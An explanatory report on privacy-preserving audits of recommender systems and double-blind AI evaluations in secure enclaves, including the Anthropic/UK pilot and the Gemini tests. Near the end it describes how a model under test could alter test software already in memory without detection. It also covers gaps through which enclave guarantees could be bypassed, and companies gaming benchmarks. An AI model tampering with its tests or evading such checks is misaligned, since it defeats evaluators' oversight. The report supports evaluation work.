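| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
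| Dailymotion, main algorithm | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, second algorithm | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos receive 75% of recommendations, but that figure applies only to the main algorithm. LinkedIn's new ranker looks slightly less even than the old one, although their ranges overlap. The gap between the companies is much larger, but the comparison is rough because LinkedIn's data included only the first post in each session. Posts on a professional network also often circulate among the author's contacts, while a video site can recommend the same video to everyone.

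The audits measured which industries appeared on LinkedIn, how Dailymotion treated violent and sexual videos, and how evenly both sites spread attention. They did not measure radicalisation, which was the reason for the initiative. To do that, researchers would have to find out whether recommendations change how users behave towards extremist material or what they think of it. The audits showed that outsiders could get answers from a platform's real data without seeing it, but they did not answer the question that Knott and colleagues had asked.

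### Searching a language model's training data

EleutherAI and OpenMined tried the same workflow on the text used to train a language model. EleutherAI acted as the AI developer and hosted a private dataset of over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, but the UK AI Safety Institute had contributed a non-public collection with a lot of information about certain biological agents. The evaluator had to find out whether the dataset contained material on three of these agents, which stood in for more dangerous pathogens: *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium; the influenza virus; and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults.

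The evaluator searched with TF-IDF, which scores a document by how often it contains a search term and gives more weight to terms that are rare in the collection. EleutherAI measured precision, the share of flagged documents that were about the agent, and recall, the share of all documents about the agent that the searches found.

| Agent (search term) | Recall | Precision | Share of dataset flagged |
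|---|---|---|---|
| Soil bacterium ("subtilis") | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| Influenza virus ("influenza") | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| Respiratory syncytial virus ("RSV") | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

The search for the bacterium worked best, probably because its name has few variants. About nine in ten of the documents flagged for RSV were irrelevant, and the search missed 40% of the relevant ones. Many of the missed documents described products and laboratory reagents. EleutherAI considered recall especially important, because a large model can learn from even a few relevant documents.

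EleutherAI could calculate these scores only because it already knew which documents were about the agents. In a real audit, nobody would have that list. If a search found nothing, the evaluator could not tell whether the dataset was clean or the search had missed relevant documents. If a search as imprecise as the one for RSV found a few documents, all of them might be false alarms. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure how well their method works on other data before they run it remotely.

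The release step also left the evaluator dependent on the owner, because EleutherAI inspected the flagged documents itself and gave the evaluator only a summary. It suggested that a developer could release a small sample to show the evaluator what kinds of document a search was catching. It also acknowledged that evaluators would want stronger evidence that the code had run as agreed and on the promised data.

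### Missing data and distorted results

A company can avoid an embarrassing finding by refusing the request, but the evaluator will know about the refusal and can make it public. It is much harder to detect that a company deleted part of a log or left out a column before uploading the data. The mock data doesn't help, because it copies the structure of whatever the company chose to upload.

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how much restrictions on data distort an audit. They trained models on two public datasets. One model predicted whether about 25,800 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted whether about 221,700 people in New York state had public health insurance. They set aside 30% of each dataset for auditing and tested whether each model treated racial groups differently. Then they degraded the audit data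 in several ways and checked whether an auditor would still reach the same conclusion.

Differential privacy had little effect on the reliability of the audit results. Zaccour and colleagues added noise to tables that counted each model's correct and incorrect predictions for each group. With more than 5,000 people, the results were reliable even at an epsilon of 0.05. At that setting, the noise changes each count by about 20 on average, which matters little when most counts are in the hundreds or thousands. With only 1,000 people, the auditor needed an epsilon of about 0.5.

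Small samples and missing data caused more trouble. In one test, the model was somewhat more likely to label Black people as future reoffenders, but more than 10% of random samples of 1,000 people showed the opposite disparity, as did 25% of samples of 500. Removing 1% of the values of the five most important variables, for the disadvantaged group only, pushed over a quarter of the estimates outside the normal range. Leaving out an important variable could hide a large disparity when auditors had to run the model on the incomplete records. Auditors avoid this last problem if they use a log that already contains the model's decisions.

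Synthetic data performed worst. Zaccour and colleagues generated artificial records with four programs, and in every case where the real data showed a disparity, the artificial data understated it. One program, PrivBayes, made both models look fair however biased they were. Evaluators using PySyft work with mock data only to draft code, and the published result comes from the real records, so these errors are not a serious objection to PySyft.

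The LinkedIn audit compares well by these standards. It used noisy totals from a very large dataset, and Zaccour and colleagues cite it to show what such access can achieve when the company cooperates and the auditors have enough freedom in their queries. But their simulations covered only simple comparisons between two groups, so they don't show how noise affects a Gini coefficient. The researchers also argue that noisy totals should not replace access to individual records, which auditors need to work out why a disparity exists. PySyft partly meets this objection, because the evaluator's code can use individual records while the evaluator sees only the output.

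An evaluator has to know what a company records before asking for it, so more privacy technology would not solve the problem of missing columns. Knott and colleagues recommend that outside researchers talk directly to the engineers who build recommender systems. Companies had mostly sent lawyers and policy staff to such discussions.

### Manual review and readiness for use

Reviewing code by hand is slow, and the reviewer needs to understand both Python and privacy. The UK government's entry lists companies' ability to review requests at their own pace as an advantage. For the evaluator, this can mean a long wait, especially if the mock data was misleading and the code needs several rounds of changes.

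Wagh and colleagues propose giving some of this work to a language model. The data owner would write rules in plain language, such as a ban on personal information in the output or a minimum of 100 participants, and the model would check each request against them. The proposal includes sample code for such a reviewer but no test of how often it would approve a program that leaks data. A malicious evaluator could also try to write code that the model would wrongly approve, so a company with sensitive records would probably still want a person to check each request.

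It is also unclear how much an organisation can do with PySyft without OpenMined's help. In July 2026 the UK government's entry, *OpenMined*, still warned that pilots on private data need that help. The text is probably older than the current software, since it calls the server a "Domain", the name OpenMined used before version 0.9. The documentation for the Datasite versions doesn't repeat the warning, but it says that it is incomplete and leaves out many features.

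An outside comparison from September 2026, *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues), rated 14 systems for training models across hospitals on five requirements. PySyft fully met the requirement for privacy and security controls. It partly met those for reusable workflows, for finding suitable patients without exposing their records, and for keeping a record of approvals and versions. It did not meet the requirement for converting different hospitals' data into a common format. None of the 14 systems met all five, and Süwer and colleagues were introducing a competing system of their own. Their requirements also suit hospital research better than audits of a single company.

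OpenMined was a partner in the LinkedIn, Dailymotion and EleutherAI trials, so none of them shows whether a company and an auditor could manage without its help.

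## Evaluating AI models inside secure enclaves

Code approval worked for LinkedIn and Dailymotion because the auditors had nothing they needed to keep secret from the companies. An evaluator testing a language model usually needs to keep the test questions secret, because the test loses its value once the company has seen them.

If the evaluator uses the company's API, every prompt reaches the company in readable form and may end up in training data, even by accident. A later model could then score well because it has already seen the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of such leaks. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of the 31 models they tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that leaks inflate the scores of larger models more. Companies can promise not to log an evaluator's prompts, but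 the evaluator has no way to check.

The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but companies are reluctant to hand over their weights. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no company has ever given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that the evaluator could keep its benchmark secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect both sides' secrets, and that existing methods protect the evaluator's especially poorly.

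In a double-blind evaluation, the company and the evaluator send their secrets to a secure enclave that neither can look into. This keeps the test out of the training data, but it doesn't prevent every way of gaming a benchmark. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier lab that tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best result. A company could do the same with a secret test if the evaluator let it run the test repeatedly.

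### How an enclave protects data

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect customers from cloud companies. A cloud company can normally read the memory of its own machines, and it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

The manufacturer burns a unique secret into each chip, and the chip uses the secret to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone at the cloud company who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.

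For attestation, the chip uses the signing key to sign a hash of the enclave's software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code changes. Attestation is reassuring only if the software itself is safe. An administrator who can log in remotely, for example, could change the program after the chip has signed the hash. An enclave therefore needs an operating system without remote login, and applications that can send out little or nothing.

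*Double Blind Evals* describes how to turn a signed hash into a guarantee that outsiders can check. In the first step, measurement, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control as the machine starts up, from the firmware up to PySyft. The chip signs the list of hashes. The signed report also includes a public key newly created by the enclave, so users can encrypt their data for that enclave.

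A list of hashes is of little use unless people know which code each hash came from. Programmers publish source code, but computers run a compiled version, and compiling the same source twice can give slightly different files. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the public source gets an identical file and so the same hash. Without one, a user can tell that the software hasn't changed but not which source code it was compiled from.

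Each user then verifies the report before sending any data by checking the signature, comparing the hashes with the ones they expect, and looking for a random number they supplied, which shows that nobody has reused an old report. A user who can't rebuild the software can rely on someone else who has, and one honest person can expose a fake by publishing a mismatch.

The chip's firmware is secret, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for that layer. But every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't install a special version to spy on one of them.

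### Two parties and hidden code

*Double Blind Evals* uses a classic puzzle to explain how two people can share an enclave. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes two balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave with this program, then both check the signed hash and send in their balances.

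In an AI evaluation, the company supplies the weights and the evaluator supplies the prompts. PySyft runs code only after both parties have approved it, and they decide beforehand who receives the result. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special privileges.

The millionaires could both read the whole program, but an AI company may want to hide its inference code, which turns weights and a prompt into an answer. The evaluator may also want to hide its grading method. If either could add unrestricted hidden code, that code might send the other's secrets out of the enclave.

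OpenMined's answer is an allowlist of approved functions. Even a secret program consists mostly of ordinary operations, such as PyTorch's function for adding two tensors. The company can black out the lines that reveal the model's design, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those lines call only functions on the list. Adding tensors is safe because it can't send a message to another computer, but a function that starts a network server would not be on the list. The evaluator doesn't learn how the model works but can be fairly confident that the hidden lines won't leak the prompts.

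Hidden grading code is harder to control, because the evaluator receives its output. A program that only adds and multiplies could still return a thousand of the model's weights labelled as scores. *Double Blind Evals* requires that the functions available to the evaluator not leak intellectual property, but doesn't explain how to decide which functions meet this requirement. The company would probably also need to limit the size and form of the results.

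### The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK

The British government began working with OpenMined through its Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of the UK AI Safety Institute. By its second progress report, the Taskforce had 11 technical partners, including OpenMined.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how the institute and Anthropic then tried a double-blind evaluation with public stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. Each ran a Datasite with its real asset and a mock version. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an H100, NVIDIA's first GPU with enclave features.

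The approval process resembled the one in the earlier audits, except that both organisations had to sign the researcher's code. The code came with rules for how the enclave could use the real assets. After services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the enclave, the model and the questions went to it over an encrypted connection. When the computation finished, the researcher received the results and the enclave shut down. Neither side could hide its code, so Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code and the researcher could see the model's architecture.

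The participants, all on one call, wrote, approved and ran the code in 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The participants spent the other 27 minutes reaching an agreement. They found the technical detail overwhelming and wanted something like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

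Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and data were in the enclave. That is consistent with 71 seconds, but it is far too loose a limit to describe the computation. They may have been counting a longer session or another run. OpenMined's figures are more useful because they separate the computer's work from the people's.

The 28 minutes doesn't include the time each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part. Trask and colleagues planned to judge the pilot partly by that time, but they report no figure for it. If real secrets were involved, lawyers and security staff would probably take much longer to give permission than the call took.

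### The 2026 Gemini evaluations

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model it calls "frontier class". The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on outside audits. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own unreleased prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

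AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In an ordinary API test, the company would have received the prompts, and MLCommons could no longer have counted them as secret.

The enclave ran on Google Cloud with an Intel processor, a single H100 and version 0.10 of PySyft. Google sent the weights to the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then graded. AVERI therefore received full answers, whereas the general design in *Double Blind Evals* returns only summary figures. This probably revealed little that Google needed to keep private, because anyone who uses Gemini can see its answers.

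| | 2024 pilot | 2026 evaluation by AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closed weights |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, public | Reserved AILuminate prompts |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Processors | AMD and NVIDIA H100 | Intel and NVIDIA H100 |
| Code visible to the evaluator | All of it | Part of it |
| Time reported | 28 minutes 3 seconds | None |
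| Scores reported | None | None |

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) refers readers to *Double Blind Evals* for the findings, but the latter contains no scores for either evaluation. It also doesn't give the number of prompts or say who graded the answers in the Singapore test. OpenMined's account has no scores either. The evaluations are therefore evidence that the organisations could run such a test, but not of how safe the model is. Scores could also have helped measure the benefit of secrecy. If Gemini had done much better on older AILuminate prompts than on the reserved ones, contamination would have been a likely explanation.

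*Double Blind Evals* claims to be the first only in combining one organisation's frontier-class model with another's closed benchmark. MLCommons' MedPerf project had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space, the same Google Cloud service.

### How much the evaluators had to trust Google

Isaac and colleagues write that the evaluator could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the prompts. The claim about the prompts is weaker, because *Double Blind Evals* reports several gaps, all of which put the evaluator at risk.

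Some of Google's inference code was never inspected or checked against an allowlist. Gemini's software includes proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted this. The uninspected code had to process the prompts, so in principle it could have copied them. The model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, but *Double Blind Evals* doesn't say whether anything prevented the uninspected code from opening a different connection.

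The operating system in Google's Confidential Space is open source, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can compile the source and get the same file. Evaluators can compare the enclave's hash with the one Google publishes, but they can't independently confirm that the published hash matches the public source code.

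Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the ideal design, each participant verifies the report without relying on a central service or another participant.

These gaps matter more because Google also owned the cloud. The guarantees in *Double Blind Evals* assume that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude. In the 2024 pilot, the cloud company was Microsoft, which had no part in the evaluation, so Anthropic would have needed outside help to spy on the institute's questions. In 2026, Google had both a reason to look at the prompts and physical control of the machines. It would still have needed Intel's or NVIDIA's help to forge a chip's signature. But if AVERI relied only on Google's verdict on the signature, Google could have approved the wrong software without either chip maker's help.

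Researchers have found hardware weaknesses in several generations of enclaves. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, notes that enclaves generally offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

There is no sign that Google tried any of this, and it would have been a strange risk to take for one benchmark's prompts. The setup also protects well against accidental leaks, which are more likely. With an ordinary API, prompts can enter a company's logs unintentionally, whereas here someone at Google would have had to build a way to extract them. This protection might not be enough for a government testing a model with classified questions.

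Another weakness is that Google chose which weights to send, and *Double Blind Evals* describes no check that its customers use the same ones. A company could submit a more cautious version for testing and release another. An enclave could sign a hash of the weights it tested, but users would need similar proof of which weights the public service runs. That may become more practical, since *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing enclaves for customers' private conversations and that Anthropic has published a paper on the idea.

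Most of the evidence about the Gemini evaluations also comes from the participants. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, all from organisations that took part, and half of them are at Google. Trask, the first author and the software's founder, is listed under both OpenMined and Google, whose model the software was protecting. Google and AVERI both have people in the MLCommons working group on AI risk, although MLCommons did not share the reserved prompts widely within its groups. But AVERI and the Singapore institute had a reason to be careful, because their own prompts were at risk.

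### Larger models

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dates from June 2025, according to Epoch AI, so it was 14 months old when Google announced the evaluations. It is also one of Google's smaller models, and it ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 such GPUs, leaving no memory for processing prompts. The workshop's summary concludes that current enclaves don't suit models of this size.

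*Double Blind Evals* names clusters of enclaves as the next step. The GPUs would need encrypted connections to one another, but the timing of their messages could still reveal details of a model's design. The 2024 pilot had already identified this timing problem as one for further research. Speed is less of a concern on a single GPU, where NVIDIA's documentation puts the overhead at less than 5%. Reports on both pilots cite this figure, but neither pilot measured the overhead on its own model.

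Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models during tests of dangerous skills. They suggest that if a model tampered with its test software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But as they describe it, the chip measures software while it loads. Unless the enclave kept checking itself, a model could change a program already in memory without being detected, much like an administrator who logs in after the chip has signed the hash.

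Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 to OpenMined for using PySyft and secure enclaves to evaluate frontier models. That is about seven times the budget announced for the Christchurch Call project. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the grant. OpenMined credits the organisation with supporting the work from early prototypes to the Gemini evaluations.

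In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organisations will use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards for measuring AI systems, including their effect on workers' productivity.
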